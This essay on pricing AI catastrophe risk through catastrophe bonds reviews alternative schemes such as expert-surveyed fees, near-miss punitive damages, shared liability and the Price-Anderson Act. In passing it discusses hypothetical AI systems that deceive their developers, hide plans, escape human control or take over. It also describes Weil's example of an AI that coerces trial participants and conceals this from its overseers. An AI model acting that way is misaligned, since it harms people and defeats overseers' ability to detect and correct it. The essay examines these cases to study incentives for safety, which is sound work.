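Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose 2% of the collateral per year on average. They offer this as an assumption, with no model behind it. On top of the expected loss, they add four to six times as much again, because the true risk is so uncertain:

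coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

They consider this broadly consistent with how the market has priced new and uncertain risks. Their multiples are 5 to 7 when calculated in the usual way, on the whole spread, and the historical range they cite goes up to about 5. The price is therefore somewhat higher than their comparison implies.

Reti and Weil then estimate the total collateral from what developers might be willing to pay. They think each leading developer might accept a premium of about $10 million, since these companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. Five of them (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would together pay $50 million. Dividing that by 14% and by 10% gives total collateral of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil call this a floor and suggest that the market could grow to between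 $3 billion and $5 billion within years, particularly if regulators made the cover compulsory.

### What halving the risk would save

At those prices, one developer can buy between $71 million and $100 million of cover for $10 million a year. If investors lose everything when the trigger is met, the expected loss, as a share of the cover, equals the chance of disaster. At a multiple of 4 on Reti and Weil's count, the developer pays five times the expected loss. For $100 million of cover, that is $10 million a year if the chance of disaster is 2%. If the developer cuts the chance to 1%, and investors notice or the index reflects the change, it pays $5 million a year and so saves $5 million.

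If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, cutting its yearly chance by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion a year to society, 200 times what the developer saves.

A larger bond would narrow the gap. Let K be the collateral, D the damage, m the multiple and Δp the reduction in the yearly chance of disaster. Then

developer's saving = (1 + m) × Δp × K

society's gain = Δp × D

The two are equal when K = D / (1 + m). With D at $100 billion and m at 4, K is $20 billion. The bond can be much smaller than the damage because investors charge five times the expected loss, which makes the developer's reward for reducing the risk five times as large. Δp cancels out, so the same bond gives the right incentive for large and small precautions.

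| Collateral | Yearly coupon at a 2% risk | Saving from cutting the risk to 1% | Saving as a share of society's $1 billion gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $500 million | $50 million | $25 million | 2.5% |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $250 million | 25% |
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion | 100% |

The $20 billion is for one developer, and it is at least four times what Reti and Weil hope the whole market might reach.

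For companies of this size, $5 million is very little. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5 million about every 38 minutes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue was $17 billion, or $185 million a day, so a precaution that cost it one day's revenue would use up 37 years of savings on the bond. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*), and it is on track to burn $45 billion in cash this year, or about $5 million an hour (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). Neither company would delay a release for $5 million, though that sum might cover an extra round of outside testing.

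A large developer could afford a $20 billion bond. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, and the bond's coupon of $2 billion a year is about 3% of that. Finding investors willing to risk $20 billion on one company's conduct would be much harder.

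Even $20 billion may be too low, because the calculation assumes that the whole coupon shrinks in proportion to the risk. If investors kept charging eight points for their uncertainty whatever the developer did, the coupon would fall only from 10% to 9%. The saving on a $100 million bond would be $1 million, and the bond would have to be as large as the damage itself. The AI risk bond model, with the risk aversion used earlier, gives a result between these two, with the spread dropping from 3.9 points to 1.9 and about $50 billion of collateral needed.

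A developer could also lower its coupon by reducing investors' uncertainty. If it opened itself to inspection and investors cut the multiple from 4 to 2, the coupon would fall from 10% to 6% with no change in the danger. That would save $4 million, almost as much as halving the risk. The bond might therefore encourage transparency more than safety, at least at first.

The calculation also leaves out what the developer could already lose in court. A company that expected to pay the full $100 billion in damages would already have the $1 billion incentive without a bond. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so in theory it could pay, though it has promised far more than that to its suppliers. The bond would add the most incentive where the developer is smaller or courts are unlikely to hold it responsible.

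Those are also the cases where a developer has little reason to buy one. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers that insurance probably would not work without liability. The same applies to a voluntary bond, since a company that does not expect to owe damages gets little protection for the coupon it pays. Reti and Weil's design allows for both voluntary and compulsory cover, but weak liability and the judgment-proof problem are both reasons to make it compulsory. Governments already require oil producers to post bonds for cleaning up their wells. A government that required AI bonds would also have to choose their size, which would largely determine how strong the incentive was.

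### When the bond makes carelessness cheaper

Suppose a developer sells a bond with a coupon fixed at $10 million a year for three years. The next day it drops a precaution, which raises the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 3%. The bond would pay the first $100 million of damages the developer would otherwise owe, so the extra risk would cost the developer $1 million a year less in expected damages than it would without the bond. With the coupon fixed, the bond would therefore slightly weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. If the coupon rose at once with the risk, the developer would pay an extra $5 million a year, and dropping the precaution would cost it $4 million a year more than it would without the bond.

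This relief matters only in disasters that the developer could survive. A company with $20 billion in assets that owed $100 billion would lose everything whether or not a bond paid the first $100 million. The same payment would matter a great deal to a company facing $300 million in claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that moral hazard depends mainly on how much cover the policyholder has. A $20 billion bond would therefore create serious moral hazard unless its coupon depended on the developer's conduct, in which case it would be a powerful incentive.

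Three years is also a long time in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would double nine times during the life of the bond, a 512-fold increase. Investors would be covering systems that did not exist when they set the price. If they expected developers to become less careful after the sale, they would charge all developers more in advance, including the careful ones.

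Reti and Weil's remedy is the floating surcharge, which helps to the extent that the index reflects what has changed. Under Weil's later proposal for compulsory liability insurance, insurers would renew each policy every year and reassess the developer if it began a major new training run, released a model's weights to the public or found abilities beyond those it had tested. A bond could reset its coupon on the same occasions. A developer that hid a shortcut would still pay nothing extra for it until something went wrong.

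Another remedy is a retained first loss, which works like the deductible on a car insurance policy. If the developer had to pay the first $50 million before the bond paid anything, each extra percentage point of risk would cost it $500,000 a year in expected losses. To match the $5 million from a responsive coupon, it would have to retain $500 million, five times the size of the bond. The developer would also have to set the money aside, since a bankrupt company cannot pay a deductible. If a disaster ruined the developer anyway, a retained loss would not add to what it lost.

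Insurers can also carry out inspections and refuse a claim if the policyholder was grossly negligent. Bondholders are scattered and cannot inspect a laboratory unless the contract gives someone that right. Refusing to pay would punish the victims, so it would be better to pay them and let investors sue a negligent developer for the money. The developer would then have less of the protection it was paying for.

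*Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) warns that bonds that pay everything once losses cross a threshold may create moral hazard. If the threshold were $1 billion and the damage stood at $990 million, the developer would gain from another $10 million of damage. The paper recommends a payout that rises gradually with the loss. It also shows that, among payouts that begin at the same level of loss, the all-or-nothing kind leaves the sponsor with the highest expected net loss.

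*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates the moral hazard of an AI catastrophe bond as low, but that rating is for bonds sponsored by insurers whose customers use AI models. Neither the insurers nor their customers control what the model's developer does. In Reti and Weil's design, the developer sponsors the bond.

### Losing on the bond and on shares at once

The link between AI disasters and AI shares matters to most large investors because they already own plenty of those shares. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites an estimate that the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

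Reti and Weil suggest hedging the bond by betting against technology shares, which they present as a first opportunity to trade AI's extreme risks. This hedge would be expensive. Suppose a disaster would cut AI shares by 30%. To offset a $100 million loss on the bond, an investor would have to bet against about $333 million of shares. If those shares rose by 3% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $10 million, the whole coupon. Options that pay out only after a crash would limit the loss, but the investor would have to pay for them from the coupon. The hedge could also fail, because a disaster caused by one developer might send customers to its rivals and raise the rivals' share prices.

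The bond would suit a fund already betting against AI shares, since the coupon would help pay for that position. It would appeal less to the specialist funds that buy most catastrophe bonds, whose clients chose them to avoid stock market swings. Luca Albertini of the fund manager Leadenhall has argued that such capital needs the right fund structures before it can take on AI risk (Willard, 2026, *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*).

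The link to share prices could strengthen the incentive. Investors who feared losing on both their shares and the bonds at once would demand a higher multiple, so a developer that reduced the risk would save more on each dollar of collateral. But the bonds would have fewer buyers and would probably be smaller.

### What investors cannot find out for themselves

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Cristian Trout and more than thirty co-authors published in July 2026, gives reasons to doubt that these bonds would reveal much about AI's worst risks. A market can combine what its members know, but the people who know most about a model's dangers work for the developer. The bonds are also complex and need an expensive assessment before anyone can sell them. For a small bond, that cost could cancel the benefit. An assessment costing $5 million a year would use up everything that the developer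 in the example saved by halving its risk.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in conventional insurance for AI. Weil is also a listed author, although the report says that listed authors do not necessarily agree with all of it. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Reti and Weil's design already includes audits, disclosure and an index, so they accept that a bond needs them.

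The bond would add investors who lose money if the assessment is wrong, and it could reflect extreme risks better than an insurance policy. Weil concedes in his July essay that such risks would barely affect an insurer's premium, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer. Bondholders pay the whole principal in advance, so they have to take seriously the risk of losing it, however large the disaster.

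Bondholders do not have to care how bad the disaster would be. Someone who holds $100 million of an all-or-nothing bond loses $100 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. The index could add a surcharge for severity, but that judgment would come from its staff, not the market.

### What an unsold bond would reveal

Reti and Weil would treat a failed sale as a sign of high risk, but it would be a weaker sign if such bonds often failed to sell even when the risk was low.

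Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is unacceptably high, and that a bond on such a risk would fail to sell nine times out of ten. If a bond on an acceptable risk would fail to sell only one time in ten, a failed sale should raise the regulator's estimate from 30% to 79%. But if a bond on an acceptable risk would fail to sell seven times out of ten, because it was new, complicated and hard to resell, the estimate should rise only to 36%.

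The second case looks closer to the truth. By early September 2026, no cyber catastrophe bonds had been sold that year under Rule 144A, the American rule that lets issuers sell securities to large institutions without public registration. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance and reinsurance markets. An AI bond would face the same conditions, along with a disputed trigger and the link to share prices, so it could easily go unsold even if the danger were small.

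A high price would be almost as hard to interpret. If investors demanded a coupon of 25%, they might believe the expected loss was 5% and want Reti and Weil's multiple of 4. Or they might agree with the original 2% and want a multiple of 11.5 because they disliked the product.

Comparing two developers' bonds would be more informative. If both developers offered bonds of the same size, with the same trigger, on the same day, the novelty of the product and the state of the market would affect both. If investors then accepted 10% from one developer but demanded 20% from the other, the difference would have to come from the developers themselves, such as how dangerous they seemed or how much they had disclosed. Reti and Weil expect investors to compare companies this way, guided by the index. But if investors relied on the index alone, the difference in price would only reflect the developers'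 index scores.

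## Disasters too large for any bond, and what could cover them

Reti and Weil think AI catastrophe bonds might at first raise $500 million of collateral, which would cover 0.5% of a $100 billion disaster. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident has already passed $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that AI could cause direct losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and for comparison puts the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. The same $500 million would cover less than 0.005% of a loss that large.

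Growth in the catastrophe bond market would not close the gap. E&E News' *Insurers sold record amount of catastrophe bonds in 2025, report says* puts the whole market at a record $61.3 billion. Even if investors moved all of that money into AI bonds, it would cover only 0.6% of a $10 trillion loss. A bond can be smaller than the damage and still give a developer the right incentive. But by the calculation that gave $20 billion as the right size for a $100 billion disaster, a $10 trillion disaster would need a $2 trillion bond.

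A bond that pays court awards would probably also leave out much of the wider economic damage from a disaster, because courts seldom make a defendant compensate everyone whose business suffers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which deaths and destroyed property made up only $56 billion. Most of the rest came from fear, which changed how people spent. Insurers added to the damage by suddenly withdrawing coverage, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects.

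### Why the spread cannot contain the chance of extinction

With human extinction, even an enormous bond would fail, because its price would not reflect the risk. Investors value a dollar according to the circumstances in which they will receive it. A dollar that arrives in a depression, when they are short of money, is worth more to them today than a dollar that arrives in a boom. Economists call this value the stochastic discount factor: what a dollar in a given future is worth to investors now. To price an asset, multiply its payoff in each possible future by the discount factor for that future, then take the average, weighted by probability:

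price = E[M × Y]

Here M is the discount factor, Y the payoff and E the average. If nobody survives, nobody can spend the dollar, so M is zero. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of Treasury yields around AI releases, work out what follows for two assets, A and B, that pay out on the same date. The chance of survival multiplies both prices equally, so it cancels when one price is divided by the other:

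price of A / price of B = E[M × A, given survival] / E[M × B, given survival]

The ratio therefore depends only on scenarios in which someone survives. The argument makes the seemingly safe assumption that investors place no value on payments made after everyone is dead.

Suppose a catastrophe bond pays $100 in a year unless a covered disaster happens, and that disaster has a 2% chance of happening if humanity survives. For simplicity, suppose also that investors value a dollar equally with or without the disaster, and that a safe bond paying $100 in a year would sell for $95 if there were no risk of extinction.

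| Chance of extinction within the year | Price of the safe bond | Price of the catastrophe bond | Catastrophe bond as a share of the safe bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $95.00 | $93.10 | 98% |
| 1% | $94.05 | $92.17 | 98% |
| 5% | $90.25 | $88.45 | 98% |

At a 5% risk of extinction, the safe bond's yield rises from 5.3% to 10.8%, and the catastrophe bond's yield rises by almost the same amount, from 7.4% to 13.1%. The spread widens by a tenth of a percentage point, only because both bonds are cheaper. If investors disliked the covered disaster more, the ratio of the catastrophe bond's price to the safe bond's would be below 98%, but it would still be the same in every row.

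Governments and homebuyers would pay the higher safe yield too, not just the developer that caused the danger. Since the collateral earns the safe return, a developer that raised the risk of extinction from zero to 5% would pay almost the same coupon as before.

The coupon could even fall as a developer's systems became more dangerous. For example, a system might have a 4% chance of escaping human control. Half of the possible escapes would be survivable disasters that the bond covers, and half would kill everyone. Given survival, the chance of a payout is about 2%. The developer then builds a more capable system that is just as likely to escape, but nine in ten escapes would kill everyone. The risk of extinction rises from 2% to 3.6%, while the chance of a payout, given survival, drops to about 0.4%. Investors would therefore accept about a fifth of the old coupon.

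A catastrophe could make a bond useless without killing everyone. Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a large enough disaster could leave no working courts to enforce a judgment. A bond that pays after a court ruling would then not pay out.

### Whether survivable disasters share the causes of extinction

Reti and Weil claim in their AI Frontiers essay that the bonds would make extinction less likely, as well as the disasters they cover. The bonds could only do this indirectly, because their price cannot reflect the risk of extinction. Survivable disasters would have to share causes with extinction, and the precautions that lower the coupon would have to work against both.

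*Foom Liability*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a reason to expect shared causes. It describes a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely fast, its values change without its owners noticing, and it then takes control and kills everyone. Hanson expects many near misses for every complete version of this scenario, because so many specific things have to go wrong. For example, the system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners without being able to do much damage.

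Some evidence already exists of deliberate misuse that resembles the feared disasters on a smaller scale. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites reports that in November 2025 Anthropic caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model to spy on dozens of targets, and that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Monitoring that catches spies could also catch someone planning to attack a power grid. If a bond covered large cyberattacks, its coupon would reward that monitoring.

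The assumption looks much weaker for a system that deceives its developer. Weil observes that a clumsy system gives itself away by misbehaving when little is at stake, but one that understands its situation better might behave well until it could do something far more ambitious. There would then be few survivable disasters for investors to learn from, so they would see a good safety record and accept a low coupon.

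Weil concedes that precautions against small disasters may also do little to prevent large ones. For example, a developer could keep its strongest model away from customers and use it only to build the next model. That would prevent most lawsuits and so reduce the coupon, but the developer could still lose control of the model inside its own laboratory. Weil sees no strong reason to think that either problem is likely, but neither can be confidently ruled out, since nobody knows how many near misses to expect before a fatal disaster.

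### Who would set the price instead

Several proposals are designed to charge developers for risks that no bond could cover. Most at least partly replace the market price with an estimate by officials, experts or courts.

| Scheme | Who pays, and when | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Government indemnity | The developer, for each large training run | A survey of experts and an official estimate of the damage |
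| Apocalypse insurance | The developer, in advance, to everyone it puts at risk | An estimate of the risk, from a source nobody has settled |
| Near-miss damages | The developer, after a smaller accident | A court's estimate, which an insurer could then price |
| Shared residual liability | Other developers, after a disaster | The unpaid damages and an official formula |
| Developer-owned mutual | Its members, through premiums | The mutual's own assessment |
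| Price-Anderson nuclear scheme | Reactor owners, partly in advance and partly after an accident | Insurers' prices for the first layer and the law for the second |

### A government fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government take on AI developers' liability for catastrophes and charge them for it. Any developer training a model with more than a certain amount of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, would have to join. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate how likely each one was.

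Suppose the experts surveyed put the chance that a training run would lead to a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected damage would be $1 billion, and a developer that persuaded the experts it had halved the risk would save $500 million. Nobody would have to put up $10 trillion in collateral. Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay for extinction, but the developer would already have paid the fee.

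The survey would include the developers themselves, since they know the most about their systems. They also have the most obvious reason to lie. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

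score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share that respondents predicted)

Suppose respondents are asked whether a certain kind of training run has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. They typically predict that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. A yes then scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and a no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

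The scoring rewards honest answers. An expert who has seen worrying test results takes them as a hint that other experts have seen something similar. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group as a whole will predict, so "yes" gives her the best expected score. An expert who has seen reassuring results reasons the same way about "no". This works only if each respondent believes that a large enough majority of the others will be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to greatly outnumber developers.

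The payments would also have to outweigh a developer's interest in a low fee. Trout suggests making them very large, or ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. Under the second option, developers could still agree to understate the risk to lower one another's fees, though each could gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But a developer whose answers affect only its rivals' fees also has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

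The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for reporting what they believe, so if they all share a mistaken belief, the survey results will be wrong too. Investors can also share mistaken beliefs, but they lose money when the disaster happens.

The fee may also fail to reward care. Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for indemnity because they depended on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to take other precautions. A fee based only on effective compute would have the same defect, since it would encourage developers to train smaller models but not safer ones. Trout does mention individual fees, but these would reward care only if the experts knew enough about each developer's safeguards to distinguish safer developers from less safe ones.

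Trout would spend the money on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research that several developers support. He recommends quadratic financing, a matching scheme in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If one developer gave $100 million, the project would get $100 million and no public money. If four developers gave $25 million each, the project would get $400 million, including $300 million from the government. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but it also gives a single contributor an incentive to pose as several.

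The government could also ask insurers for estimates. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should also require them to price the most severe AI risks. Insurers have more practice than most experts at pricing rare events, but an insurer loses nothing if it prices a hypothetical policy too low.

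### Paying people before the disaster

An insurer would be willing to sell cheap cover against the end of the world because it would never have to pay a claim. *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI* therefore proposes that a developer that puts people's lives at risk should have to compensate them in advance, as a condition of being allowed to take the risk.

One reader of the essay estimated a possible bill. He used a forecast of a 0.38% chance that AI would cause an apocalypse before 2100, and valued the world at 20 times its yearly economic output. Spread over 77 years, the payments came to about $100 billion a year. That is roughly $12 a year for each person alive, but also close to the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their third-quarter rates.

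The payments depend directly on the estimated risk, but there is no market to estimate it. Another reader objected that there is no data for calculating an objective probability, and a third worried that lawmakers could use their discretion over the payments to punish many harmless activities. The essay's author agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said it was meant to show the principle that taking a risk with other people's lives without being able to pay for it is a form of theft.

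Another problem is that some people would not consent to a large enough risk of death for any sum of money, just as investors in the AI risk bond model will not buy at any return once a total loss becomes too likely. If everyone had to agree, one such person could stop the project. If the government set the price instead, the payment would be more like a tax than a trade.

Under the essay's proposal, developers could pay partly with a share of the value their AI creates, which opens a loophole. A developer planning to keep 10% of an enormous future fortune could offer to keep only 9%. On paper, the extra 1% might be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but the developer would have paid nothing yet and would be no more careful than before.

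### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it tricks and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation.

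This would be enough only if near misses were common. For developers to bear the full cost of the risk, the punitive damages from near misses must add up to the harm from the catastrophes that do occur. At $2 billion per near miss, it takes 500 near misses to match the harm from one $1 trillion catastrophe. A 0.2% risk means an average of one catastrophe for every 500 such deployments, so every deployment would have to end in a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the damages would have to be $20 billion each.

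Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes the limit in similar terms. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, or $10 trillion if that loss is $10 billion. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, the limit falls to $100 billion, which is far too little for the most extreme risks. The hardest case is again a deceptive system that waits for an opportunity to cause harm.

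American law is another obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to approve awards many times the ordinary compensation. In the clinical trial case, the award would be 200 times that compensation. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules. Trout doubts it, and expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary wildly from case to case. If awards are that unpredictable, a developer might consider it safer to invest in lawyers than in safeguards.

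Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, stated or not. A jury would know more than a regulator who had to decide beforehand, because it would be looking at a system that had already failed. That would help it judge the system's behaviour, but a failed clinical trial would give it little evidence of whether the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe was 0.2%, which would make the award $2 billion, or 0.002%, which would make it $20 million.

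Hanson's version avoids the estimate by using a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

The formula is D = (H + M) × F^N, where D is the damages, H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include deception, self-improvement, theft and resistance to the owners' control. If lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 3, an accident that did $10 million of harm and involved three of the signs would cost the developer $297 million. If the same accident involved all eight, it would cost about $72 billion. Lawmakers would choose M and F in advance, so developers would know the rules, but the formula would be only as good as those choices.

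Near-miss damages could restore a role for market prices. Both Weil and Hanson would require developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would have to charge for the punitive damages it might owe. A catastrophe bond could cover the same awards. Investors would then price the chance of an accident they would survive, while the court or the formula would set the size of the award to reflect the chance of extinction.

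### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which would make the rest of the industry pay whatever a ruined developer could not. Friedman models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover a failed competitor's unpaid claims. If a developer caused $300 billion of damage and could pay only $100 billion, the other developers would together owe the remaining $200 billion. A developer with a quarter share of that would owe $50 billion.

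That company would have a strong interest in its rival's safety. If the chance of the disaster were 1% a year, its expected cost would be $500 million a year, so the company could afford to spend a good deal inspecting the rival or developing safety tools for both to use. Friedman expects developers to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and would exempt such agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

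A developer might take more risks if others shared the cost of a disaster. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible developer has spent everything it has. But he also worries about ruining a company that might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous rival. Other versions would start sharing the cost earlier and treat what the others pay as a loan.

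An official formula would divide the bill according to each company's riskiness, using figures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures mostly measure a developer's size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. The money might also be hard to collect, because a disaster that ruined one developer would probably hurt the share prices of the others just when they had to raise $200 billion.

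Developers could prepare for these bills by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a later paper by Trout, favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few leading developers for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Trout does not expect one to form without a legal requirement. He would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that a company sets up to insure only itself.

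In September 2026, Trout and two colleagues at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Kvist and Dattani, argued in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their spending on safety research. The argument has some force because the members would understand the technology better than outside investors and would lose their own money if they overlooked a danger.

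The usual precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says has been important to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the mutual provides the property insurance that pays to stabilise and clean up a damaged plant. A separate pool of insurance companies covers claims from the public. Nuclear operators would want to protect their own plants anyway, so the precedent is weaker evidence that AI developers would police one another to protect strangers.

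A mutual with five members would also struggle to build up enough money. If each member had a 1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of damage, fair premiums would bring in $5 billion a year, and the mutual would need 20 years to save enough for one disaster. It would set its own premiums, without outside investors bidding for the risk. It could still buy reinsurance or sell catastrophe bonds to cover part of its losses, and their prices would give it an outside estimate of the risk.

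### What nuclear operators pay

The United States has combined several of these ideas since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Under the scheme, private insurers provide the first $500 million of cover for each reactor site. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds about $15 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more above that.

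The Congressional Research Service puts the first two layers at $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge that the owners may also have to pay. The industry's liability ends there. The law commits Congress to consider further compensation but does not specify a funding source. The limit for an accident like Fukushima, with releases from three reactors at one site, would be $47.8 billion, about half of what Fukushima has cost.

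Only the first layer has a market price. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. Since the premium has to pay for expected losses and expenses, the insurers must think a total loss is less likely than about 1 in 450 a year. At Reti and Weil's prices, $500 million of AI cover would cost between $50 million and $70 million a year.

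The second layer works like Friedman's shared liability, because every owner pays for an accident at any reactor. Owners pay only after the accident, and the maximum is the same however well a reactor is run. They pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, which protects them from a sudden bill. A full payment would therefore take more than six years, which could leave victims waiting.

So far, the first layer has been enough. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Supporters regard this as proof that the scheme compensates victims reliably at little cost to taxpayers. Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because the owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they might cause.

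That criticism is central for AI. Weil argues that a cap on liability makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but removes the developer's reason to prevent the largest disasters. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe by other means, but nobody yet knows how to do that for an arbitrarily capable AI system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more favourable to a cap, partly because a government that promises to cover the excess can demand security measures and premiums in return.

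An AI version of the nuclear industry's scheme would have far fewer companies to share the losses. To match the nuclear industry's second layer, five developers would have to promise $3 billion each. A catastrophe bond could provide some of the first layer, where investors would still price the risk, but a law would have to set what developers owed for anything larger.

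## What Treasury yields and AI share prices reveal

The risk of extinction cancels out of a catastrophe bond's spread, but it should raise the yields on all bonds, including US Treasury bonds. The Treasury market is therefore a natural place to look for signs that investors already expect AI to transform the economy or end it. It is one of the most liquid markets in the world, and nobody has to write a trigger or find buyers first, as they would for a new catastrophe bond. Shares in AI companies also trade heavily, and their value depends more directly on how AI turns out.

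### Why hope and fear should both raise interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set out the theory in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years or doubt that they will be alive. Either belief makes savings scarcer, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate to attract them.

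The relationship is known as the Ramsey rule. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is

r = ρ + x + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary preference for having things sooner, x is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter σ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer, and in simple models it also measures their risk aversion.

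The essay's example sets ρ at 1% and σ at 1. With ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. With ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8%. Real rates in the essay's data never went above 5%.

Those figures apply only if investors are certain about what is coming. Bond yields respond much less if investors are unsure. Investors who see a 10% chance that humanity will die out within 30 years would pay 10% less for a bond that makes a single payment at the end of that period, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly yield. A 10% chance of explosive growth could add no more than that, because at most the growth would make investors so rich that the payment was worthless to them. A 50% chance would add up to 2.3 points. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that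 investors do not think a transformation is nearly certain, but they are little help in telling whether investors see a 10% chance or none.

The risk of a disaster that people would survive, the only kind a catastrophe bond can cover, lowers real interest rates instead, because a safe bond is worth more to people who have lost other wealth. If σ is still 1 and investors fear a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that would halve everyone's consumption, they would accept a real rate about one percentage point lower, because a dollar would be worth twice as much after the disaster. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would raise the rate by one point, so investors with both fears would pay the same for the bond as investors with neither.

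### What interest rates have done since 2022

In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. In the United States, the 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and ended that year at 1.6%. In 2023, Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations for these rates. Either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

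The three economists expanded the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), which used inflation forecasts from 89 countries to show that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. There is much less evidence on the effects of fearing death. The economists' original essay cites research from Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy. But they found almost no evidence on how interest rates respond to a threat to everyone.

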